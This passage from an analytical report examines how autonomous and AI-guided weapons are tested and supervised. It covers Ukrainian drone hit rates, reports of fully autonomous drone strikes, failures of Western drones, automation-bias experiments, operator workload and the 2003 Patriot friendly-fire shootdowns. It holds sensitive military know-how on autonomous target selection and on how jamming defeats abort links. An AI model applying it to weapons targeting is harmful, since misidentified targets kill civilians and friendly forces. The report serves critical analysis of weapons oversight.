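| DroneXL | 20% | 80% | Preliminary data from one brigade |

These sources are not three independent measurements of the benefit. One of the 80 percent figures was a forecast, and another came from a single brigade that used The Fourth Law's module. CSIS's interviewees agreed, but they may have been repeating the same widely known numbers. The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. Guided drones hit at least three and a half times as often as ordinary FPV drones in CSIS's figures, but only about one and a half to two and a half times as often as drones flown by skilled pilots.

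A Ukrainian drone commander called Michael disputed even that. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarizing a Forbes article, reported that his unit had tried machine guidance a couple of times with inconclusive results. The system could lock on only to targets that stood out clearly from the background, which is harder in summer. Michael said a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80 percent.

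Nobody has published a comparison in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the guidance software. Suppose drones hit 90 percent of clearly visible targets and 30 percent of hidden ones, whether or not they have the software. If crews send 80 percent of their guided drones against visible targets and the rest against hidden ones, those drones will hit 78 percent of the time. If they send 80 percent of their ordinary drones against hidden targets and the rest against visible ones, those will hit 42 percent of the time. The software would seem to have nearly doubled the hit rate, even though the difference came entirely from the choice of targets.

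The real software almost certainly helps, because a drone that keeps its target after losing the link has an advantage over one that crashes. Mex said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away without the software. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The hit rates also don't show where the misses landed.

### Drones that choose their own targets

In June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that drones had killed Russian soldiers without human control. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones flew near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked them. Tom's Hardware quoted Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later flew other drones over the area and found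 that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

If his account is true, these drones were autonomous weapons without operator supervision, like version 3 of the munition. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. His statements also provide little information about safety. Since ten drones hit only about three targets, several must have missed, found nothing or struck the same target. Those outcomes pose very different risks to anyone else in the area.

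Ukraine's defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage, UNITED24 Media reports, although the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage. Taken literally, such a ban would outlaw the guidance systems already installed in thousands of Ukrainian drones. In practice, a person's decision seems to satisfy the rule even if the drone finishes the attack alone.

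Swarms make the operator's decision about what to attack less specific. Ukraine routinely uses small groups of drones that coordinate their attacks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Decoder. An operator marks an area, a reconnaissance drone maps a route, and two armed drones determine which of them will attack and when. This is still a semi-autonomous attack if the operator has chosen a particular bunker, but not if the drones search a wood for any soldiers.

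Russia is developing similar weapons. On December 2, 2026, it attacked Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, according to the *Ukraine Drone Brief* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100. The drones over Kyiv may not have selected their own targets, because autonomous guidance can also mean that a drone navigates to a fixed location by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

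Wreckage can show what software a drone carried but not necessarily which mode it was using. AInauten's *The three words that will decide whether robots can kill people* points out that the account of a reported attack on two propane tanks in an industrial city rests on one side's analysis of wreckage, which outsiders cannot easily verify.

Both sides appear able to build fully autonomous weapons but seldom use them, as a developer for Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on a battlefield within a few years. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to KGOU's *How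 AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

### Anduril, Skydio and Shield AI

Early drones from American startups coped badly with Russian jamming. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones in 2022, and "everyone was having problems" with electronic warfare, according to a Reuters interview quoted by DroneXL (2025). Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that the company has also supplied about 100 Altius drones. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using the Altius in 2024 because the drones lost their radio link and missed targets, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*.

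Anduril says its drones have destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. That could be true even if most of the drones missed. If 10 out of 100 hit air defense systems worth $20 million each, they would destroy $200 million of equipment. The total value of the targets shows that the weapon can work, but a commander also needs to know how many drones it took. DroneXL contrasts Anduril's claim with a Ukrainian statement that 96 percent of the country's million drones were domestically made, but that figure measures supply and has little bearing on how well Anduril's Altius drone performs.

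Skydio, another American drone maker, had a similar start. Its X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies because the company had designed it around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. This was a failure of validation, because those requirements did not reflect the jamming in Ukraine. CSIS reports that Skydio had warned about the weakness. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellites. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

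In 2024, Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft flew at a Ukrainian test range while seven powerful jammers operated at once. Skeptics in NATO and the United States then demanded a trial against the real enemy, company co-founder Brandon Tseng told GovExec (2024). Ukrainian troops launched the V-BAT 40 kilometers behind the front, and it flew another 95 kilometers and found a Russian air defense battery. Ukrainian forces destroyed the battery with rockets, using coordinates the aircraft sent.

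Ukraine then ordered more than 200 of Shield AI's drones, according to CSIS. The order is better evidence than a company's press release, but this mission tested navigation and communication, not target selection. Shield AI's engineers were also there to help, which ordinary units can't count on.

### Helsing's HX-2

The German startup Helsing first supplied a simpler drone, the HF-1, which it had developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. After an order for 4,000 HF-1s, it planned to deliver 6,000 of the newer HX-2. Germany pays for the drones.

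In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a German military presentation about problems with Helsing's HX-2 drone in front-line trials. The drone had trouble taking off and lacked some of the AI components for autonomous control, according to European Pravda (2026). UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reported that jamming interrupted communication with operators and that the launch catapult had mechanical faults. Ukraine paused further orders for the drone.

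A Ukrainian document obtained by the German newspaper Die Welt counted five hits in 14 attempts with the HX-2 drone. Russian air defenses did not cause most of the misses. According to Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*, the causes included unstable video, a limited ability to find targets, and rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky maneuvers. The touch controls are a fault in human control that a test of the target-recognition software alone would miss.

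Fourteen attempts are too few to establish a hit rate, since five hits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. The result also depends on which drones the document counted. Bloomberg reported a launch rate of 25 percent. If that was right, and the 14 attempts included only drones that took off, about one in 11 drones that crews tried to launch would have hit a target.

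Helsing denied that the HX-2 often failed at takeoff and said it did not know of the presentation. It said its contract had always provided for a switch from the HF-1 to the HX-2, and that several Ukrainian units were interested in the new drone. Germany's defense ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, according to the Kyiv Post. Helsing called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging," RBC-Ukraine reported. But the company told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of their performance, which would make the early hit rate weak evidence for either side.

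UNITED24 Media reported that the HX-2 apparently entered regular combat around the beginning of March 2026, when photographs of its debris appeared on a Russian Telegram channel. DW's reporter then accompanied a crew on a mission near Pokrovsk. The motor failed to start at first, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. The crew had chosen the day for its weather, but clouds made navigation so difficult that they aborted the mission. On the next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck.

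Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, still wanted to use the HX-2. He said the HF-1 had also performed poorly at first, but Helsing had responded to feedback, and the drone now hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk. This reported improvement is the strongest argument for testing at the front, but the figure comes from one unit, and Helsing did not answer DW's question about the HX-2's current hit rate.

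### Errors that combat records miss

Combat, like trials with frontline units at home, exposes weak radio links and unreliable motors much better than it exposes unintended engagements. If jamming has cut a one-way attack drone's video, nobody may see what it hit. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators cannot easily check whether an attack was lawful. A second drone can film the result, as in the HX-2's strike on the truck, but a crew has more reason to film its intended target than the place where a lost drone came down.

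Records of errors involving friendly forces are also uneven, because some errors are easier to notice than others. CSIS reports that Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has acknowledged that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Units notice this because they lose equipment. But if a drone hits its own side's trench in an area full of enemy drones, the survivors may never learn whose drone it was.

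Companies can exploit these gaps. The Kyiv Independent found that American drone makers constantly advertise their work in Ukraine to richer militaries, although reports suggest that Western drones have not been particularly helpful there. One person it interviewed said companies could embellish their record "because nobody can fact-check." The Ukrainian soldiers DW met had found several faults in the HX-2 that they did not want to make public. They had a good reason, since the enemy could use the information, but their secrecy also keeps it from other buyers who could use it.

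Even a complete record of how autonomous drones performed at the front would be a poor guide to how they would perform in a city. Suppose a drone attacks every vehicle its software identifies as military, and the software correctly identifies 95 percent of military vehicles but mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. At a front where 99 in 100 vehicles are military, only about one attack in 1,900 would hit a civilian vehicle, so 1,000 attacks would more likely than not include no such error. In a city where one in 100 vehicles is military, about five in six attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

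The definition of a target may also have to change. ZIR's software identifies civilian cars and minivans as targets, as well as tanks and artillery. This makes sense near the front, where soldiers travel in ordinary vehicles, and Michael thought machine guidance could be particularly useful against cars and motorcycles. A pilot who picks each car can consider who is likely to be inside. If the software chose targets from the same list in a city, it would attack ordinary traffic even if it identified every vehicle correctly.

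### The school strike in Iran

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. The strike was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, but the US military was using AI to analyze data and help people identify targets. It is unclear whether the AI contributed to the error.

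Human approval cannot correct an error the approver cannot see. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but it became a school five years ago. The software recommends the building, the officer checks the recommendation against the same database, and the missile hits the right coordinates. Each step works as intended. Even an officer who does not overtrust machines would approve the strike unless someone provided a recent picture or another independent source. Testers who scored the weapon against the same database would count the strike as a success.

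The number of attacks makes such checks harder. The AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people would have worked on them in parallel. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene. Human approval may also not be enough for version 1 of the munition if its operator picks targets from a map with old labels.

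### Testing weapons in someone else's war

A company that tests an unproven weapon in Ukraine exposes other people to much of the danger. If an HX-2 does not start, the crew has to return to the launcher while Russian drones fly overhead. The company gains data and a sales argument. The US government encourages such testing, and the International Trade Administration's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide* calls the country "a unique opportunity to battle-test weapons." *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, lists Brave1's program as a hazard. The entry is an AI-generated summary that reported no harm and is not the OECD's official view.

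Ukraine responds that it invited the testing. Its government created the program and can refuse a company a permit. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to replace them in combat, so people also die while it waits for a finished product. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible." He also considers the human in the loop largely an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to the AI.

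The reply largely answers the charge that foreign companies are exploiting Ukraine. It is less convincing on the risk to civilians, particularly in Russian-occupied areas, who have no say in which drones fly over their towns. Ukraine's consent also does not change the law of war. Ukraine and Germany are both parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether its use would be lawful. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there is a clear need for clarity about autonomous weapons, which no specific binding treaty covers.

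Russia's attacks on Kyiv are much harder to defend, because the people there had not consented to any risk. The analyst Ivan Luzghin argues, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, that Russia is using the city as a test range. In 48 hours Russia sent about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight, when their optical guidance could be calibrated and residents' videos would show where they hit.

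Brave1 could reduce the danger in its own program by requiring, for each permit, the kind of trial record that Pentagon auditors lack. Ukraine could keep the details secret from Russia but show them to a prospective buyer's testers, so the buyer could check what "tested in Ukraine" means.

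## Experiments on how well people supervise autonomous systems

Records from trials and combat rarely show whether the person watching a weapon could have stopped a bad attack. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and decide when the machine gets it wrong, so they can count how often people accept its bad advice (automation bias) or reject its good advice (algorithm aversion). Directive 3000.09's standard of appropriate human judgment means little in practice if operators cannot tell good advice from bad.

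### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

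Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was highest among people who knew a little about AI, at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent among those who knew least and 16 percent among those who knew most. But about half the advice was correct, so many of these changes were improvements. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they got only 53 percent of the practice aircraft right, and guessing would get 50 percent.

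Describing an AI as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by less than two percentage points overall. The effect was larger among people with perfect practice scores, who changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 percent when it was described as still in testing.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25.

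In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice by looking carefully at the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials in those rounds, including trials in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

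Even the higher rates understate the effect, because bad advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Cadets got 77 percent right in practice, and civilians got 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon roughly one in ten correct answers and civilians one in three.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The totals match the expected number of all easier rounds with an AI adviser, which would include rounds in which the AI confirmed the participant's first answer. A participant who kept a correct answer in such a round would be counted as rejecting good advice.

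Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to civilians. The cadets' response is sensible, but operators who respond this way depend on what they hear about a product's tests. If a company exaggerates its test record, the operators who take testing most seriously may be the most misled.

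The study cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time AI was more familiar. They were also students, not experienced soldiers.

The cadets' task was easier in one respect than supervising version 2 of the invented loitering munition, which attacks what it finds unless the operator aborts. The cadets formed their own opinion first, and that opinion stood unless they changed it.

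### Random advice about simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. Participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember whether the symbol had been enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

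Participants reversed 58 percent of the identifications the robot disagreed with in the laboratory experiment (135 people) and 67 percent in an online version (423 people). Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. The results changed little when the robot looked and acted less human.

These results probably differ from the cadets' partly because Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not check the robot's advice. The symbol was no longer visible, whereas cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide. An operator with a clear picture of a truck is more like the cadets, while one whose video has frozen because of jamming is more like Holbrook and colleagues' participants. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differed in many other ways, and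 Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military targeting.

No published experiment appears to have studied soldiers who take targeting advice from a language model. Such advice is also harder to score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a language model's answer can be partly correct or subjective. A paragraph about a building might correctly describe its location, size and guards but give outdated information about its use. An error of this kind reportedly led to the school strike in Iran. An officer who checks three of the four statements about the building may reasonably feel they have verified the answer.

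### One operator and many drones

Researchers call the number of robots one person can supervise "fan-out." It depends on how often each robot needs attention and for how long. If each drone needs a decision every 5 minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds, 15 drones would occupy one operator completely (300 seconds / 20 seconds = 15).

Requests arrive at uneven intervals, so the operator needs some spare time. If they arrive at random and decisions take up a share *u* of the operator's time, a request waits an average of 20 × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)) seconds before the operator turns to it.

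| Drones | Share of the operator's time | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | Average wait of 5 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | Average wait of 20 seconds |
| 14 | 93% | Average wait of 140 seconds |
| 15 | 100% | No time to recover from any delay |
| 20 | 133% | 60 requests unanswered after an hour |

A sensible limit in this example is about ten drones. With 20, four requests arrive each minute and the operator can answer only three, so the backlog keeps growing.

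The effect of a backlog depends on what the weapon does when the operator doesn't respond. In version 1 of the munition, an operator picks each target, so an unanswered request is a missed chance to attack. Version 2 attacks unless the operator aborts within ten seconds, so a backlog leads to attacks that nobody has checked. An operator who needs 20 seconds to decide would be too late even with a single munition.

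In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using headsets that displayed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. The pilots kept a good understanding of the situation with five to ten drones, but with more they shifted toward reacting to problems as they came up. Reacting is workable in building inspection, where the software can flag a low battery. It is much less useful against targeting errors, because software that has mistaken a tractor for a rocket launcher will not raise an alert about it.

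The number of drones can also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked for the color of the one that disappeared. Adding or removing a few drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it. After small reductions, people still felt some of the strain of the larger group. An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones might therefore be less accurate when the extra drones arrive and still feel some strain after a few of them leave.

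Hunt and colleagues note that the limit for a swarm depends on the task, the controls and how the drones behave. Participants in their study also only watched, whereas in practice software could do most of the watching and leave unfamiliar problems to people. A company's claim that one person can control 50 drones therefore means little unless the company specifies what that person has to decide and how quickly.

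### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system with two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so in that mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

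On March 22, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes:

- The Patriot's criteria for recognizing such missiles covered models from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.
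- The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal.

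If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US investigators found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had acted as its commanders and trainers expected, and the failure was largely in the instructions they had given it.

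Commanders then kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before a missile was fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, describes how this safeguard failed in April. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile hit a Navy F/A-18.

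Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook a Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. If three independent checkers each miss one error in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But checkers who rely on similar displays and training are not independent, so adding more of them may help very little.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed the poor performance of the identification system, weak links between air defense units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. But the war had about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms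 would be wrong. A crew trained to expect missiles would have little reason to suspect that so many alarms were false.

The panel recommended more operator control. An Army board also recommended that the officer who gave the order be reprimanded for not destroying the Patriot missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned about overreliance on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

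### Human mistakes under fire

People also make terrible decisions that automation does little to cause. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, the crew had mistaken the downed jet for a Houthi missile, and both aviators ejected safely. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that a Navy investigation found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

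These cases are a good argument against treating human approval as a guarantee, but a weaker one for removing it, because a fair comparison would include the person and the machine working together. Suppose a recognizer picks the wrong target 5 times in 100, and its operator blocks three of those five attacks but also a tenth of the 95 correct ones. Supervision then prevents three wrongful attacks and causes nine or ten missed targets. That result would be good for a munition used near a village but disastrous for a base under attack by 100 missiles. Hawley accepts that such an attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

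We can't tell from the laboratory percentages which case a particular weapon is in. They may be too low for combat, since the volunteers were not exhausted, frightened or bored. Hawley's assignment after 2003 began when a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The simulated advisers were also wrong about half the time, while a fielded recognizer might be wrong once in 200 searches. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy, so operators may watch a better recognizer less closely.

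Other differences could make the laboratory rates too high. Soldiers can train for months on one system, ask a colleague or request images from another drone, and they are held accountable for their mistakes. The experiments are mainly useful for showing what makes supervision harder. People defer more when they are unsure of themselves and, it seems, when they cannot check the advice. The Patriot case supports this outside the laboratory, since the crews had a minute to decide and little independent information.

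### What design and training can do

Batching groups decisions so that an operator makes fewer of them. If 20 drones work in four groups of five, and an operator spends 40 seconds on each group every 5 minutes, the work takes 160 of every 300 seconds. But the operator then spends 8 seconds per drone instead of 20 seconds. Batching suits parked launchers, which can wait, better than moving trucks. A company selling control of many drones will probably test batching under a short prototype contract, because a demonstration with one operator looks impressive. The demonstration is less likely to measure how many bad targets the operator approves in a batch of good ones.

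A screen can also show how uncertain the software is. This helps only if the figures are accurate, so that about nine in ten targets marked "90 percent" are launchers. Engineers can check that easily with stored pictures, even under a short contract. Finding out whether tired soldiers act on the figures takes more work, and nobody has a reason to do it under a contract that counts only hits. According to Kahn and colleagues, interfaces that prompt people to verify the software's advice reduce automation bias best, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

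Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. This approach reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiment answered before the robot spoke and still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with, so answering first is not enough to prevent overreliance when people have no way to check their answers.

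An abort command needs a fallback for when the radio link fails. For example, the munition could break off its attack unless it has received permission within the last 30 seconds. An enemy could then defeat it with a jammer, so a company competing to score the most hits under jamming has a strong reason to make it continue instead. Prototype trials increasingly include jamming, but they usually test whether the drone reaches its target. To test the abort, testers have to cut the link at different points in the flight and record whether every munition breaks off, including those about to hit their targets.

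Training is the measure most likely to be inadequate under a short contract. The two hours of training in the first Drone Dominance fly-off may have been enough to learn the controls but not the software's rare errors. Hawley recommends extended hands-on practice with difficult cases and warns that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully autonomous.

Prototype contracts have the advantage of early contact with users. Hawley complains that traditional programs test how people and automation work together only when the design is nearly finished, and says specialists give better advice once a prototype exists.

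A startup with a prototype could directly test how well soldiers supervise it by planting wrong targets in a simulator. By the zero-failure rule, catching 29 planted errors without a miss would demonstrate a catch rate of at least 90 percent under those conditions. With one error in every 20 requests, this takes 580 decisions, or a little over three hours of work at 20 seconds each. Testers should divide that work among several soldiers. Soldiers would probably be less alert in combat because errors would be rarer.

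## What investors and companies promise and what they are paid to do

A startup could test in a few hours how many of its weapon's errors soldiers catch, but a contract that pays only for hits gives it no reason to run the test. Some founders have still promised to keep people in control of lethal decisions.

### Statements on human control

Anduril has promised several kinds of control. It has said that the operator of its Altius drone supervises attacks, and in 2023 it said that the operator approves each one. In an October 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, its founder, Palmer Luckey, argued against a blanket rule that a robot should never decide who lives and dies. He asked what moral high ground there was in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. A company spokeswoman later said he had not meant that robots should kill people on their own. In May 2025, Luckey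 told CBS that all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch.

These statements can all be true, but each needs a different test. If an operator approves every attack, testers should find out how many bad targets operators approve. A kill switch needs a working radio link, so testers should cut the link and see what the weapon does. To support the comparison with a land mine, they would have to test the recognizer on many school buses. That comparison also favors Anduril, because a munition that recognizes most buses is better than a mine, but a commander will usually be choosing between that munition and one whose operator picks each target.

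Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng said in September 2024 that neither Congress nor anyone else wanted American weapons that make the final decision to kill. Less than two years later, the Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.

When Helsing announced its HX-2 drone in December 2024, it promised that a human operator would stay "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Crews in Ukraine confirm each target, as with version 1 of the invented loitering munition, but because of the "or", Helsing's promise would also cover version 2, which attacks unless the operator aborts.

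Promises about lethal decisions also fit a boat builder such as Saronic poorly. Few people would call it a lethal decision when an uncrewed boat shoots down an approaching drone, but it is harder to say what keeps the same gun from firing on a fishing boat.

Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products "in whatever terms win procurement contracts," even if this leaves troops unsure what a weapon does. Outsiders have little to check these descriptions against. When reporters asked about crashes and hit rates, Anduril, Shield AI and Helsing gave partial figures or none. Such responses can't replace a regular public record of tests and incidents.

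### Why a startup might test too little

There is a case for expecting too little testing even if everyone involved is honest. The companies have high valuations that only large orders can justify. A good score at the next demonstration brings an order, which makes the next funding round easier.

The time spent on testing can cost a company more than the drones used in the test. Suppose the munition's maker spends $5 million a month more than it earns. A test of 299 flights uses up about $1.5 million worth of drones. If the test also delays the next order by two months, the company loses another $10 million.

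The buyer is unlikely to notice if the company skips the test. If the munition picks a wrong target once in 500 searches, there is an 85 percent chance that 81 flights will not reveal the fault. Each model in the second Drone Dominance fly-off made about that many flights on average. The company's engineers, who may have run the same software thousands of times in private, know its weak points better than an official tester who has only the finished drone. They keep that advantage when the contract leaves the recognition software with the company.

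Careful companies then have trouble competing. Suppose one company spends an extra $300 per drone on testing for rare errors, and its rival spends nothing. If the two drones get the same score, the rival can offer a lower price. On an order of 8,500 drones, the careful company would spend about $2.6 million on a quality the buyer cannot see. Economists have described the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one won't pay extra for the sound one.

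Venture investors may also accept more risk than a founder would. Suppose a company will be worth $10 billion if it wins a certain order and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose also that careful testing lowers the chance of a ruinous scandal from 5 percent to 1 percent, but lowers the chance of winning the order from 30 percent to 25 percent. The company's average value is then about $2.85 billion without the tests and $2.48 billion with them. A fund with shares in thirty companies would prefer to skip the tests, but a founder whose wealth is all in one company might not.

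This reasoning only predicts how companies will behave. The most direct evidence that they do behave this way would be a case of a company hiding faults to win a sale. Jacob Miller alleges this in his disputed complaint against Shield AI.

The companies' valuations are at least consistent with the argument. Shield AI's valuation more than doubled from about $13 billion in the months after Reuters reported its crashes and injuries, and the purchase of Echodyne accounts for only part of the increase. Investors may have judged that the faults were fixable or that the orders would come anyway.

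### Why it might test anyway

A fatal error could end a young company with one main product and one main customer. Even a nonfatal accident can reduce revenue, as it did for Shield AI in 2024 after its aircraft injured a sailor. But the risk of such losses gives companies a reason to test only if errors are likely to become known. Suppose an untested fault has a 2 percent chance of causing a wrongful attack that would destroy a company worth $1 billion if it became public. If every such attack became public, the expected loss would be $20 million, and it would be worth paying $11.5 million for a test that would find the fault. If only one attack in five became public, the expected loss would be $4 million, less than the price of the test. An attack by a munition that loses its radio link and destroys itself on impact is closer to the second case.

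This calculation leaves out the victims' losses, and American law makes it hard to add them. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 Boyle decision, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that has never measured how often its recognizer mistakes a bus for a launcher therefore has little knowledge of that danger to disclose. But a startup that designs a weapon before the government has specified anything may find it harder to use this legal defense.

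A startup also pays for its own development and often sells at a fixed price, so it pays for its mistakes. If 8,500 drones each need a $500 repair, the company loses $4.25 million. I think this is the best of the replies, because a company that pays for repairs has a strong reason to catch bad motors and weak radios early. It has much less reason to catch errors that no customer will notice or return a drone over.

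Traditional contractors' incentives are weak in a different way. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays for the tests, so the company has no reason to avoid them. But the government also pays for repairs, so the company loses little by getting the first design wrong. The main safeguard in those programs is an independent tester whom the company neither chooses nor pays. A startup selling through a prototype agreement has a stronger incentive to build a working product, but fewer people check whether it works.

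### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and does not build weapons, is the clearest case of a supplier refusing to sell without limits on use. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

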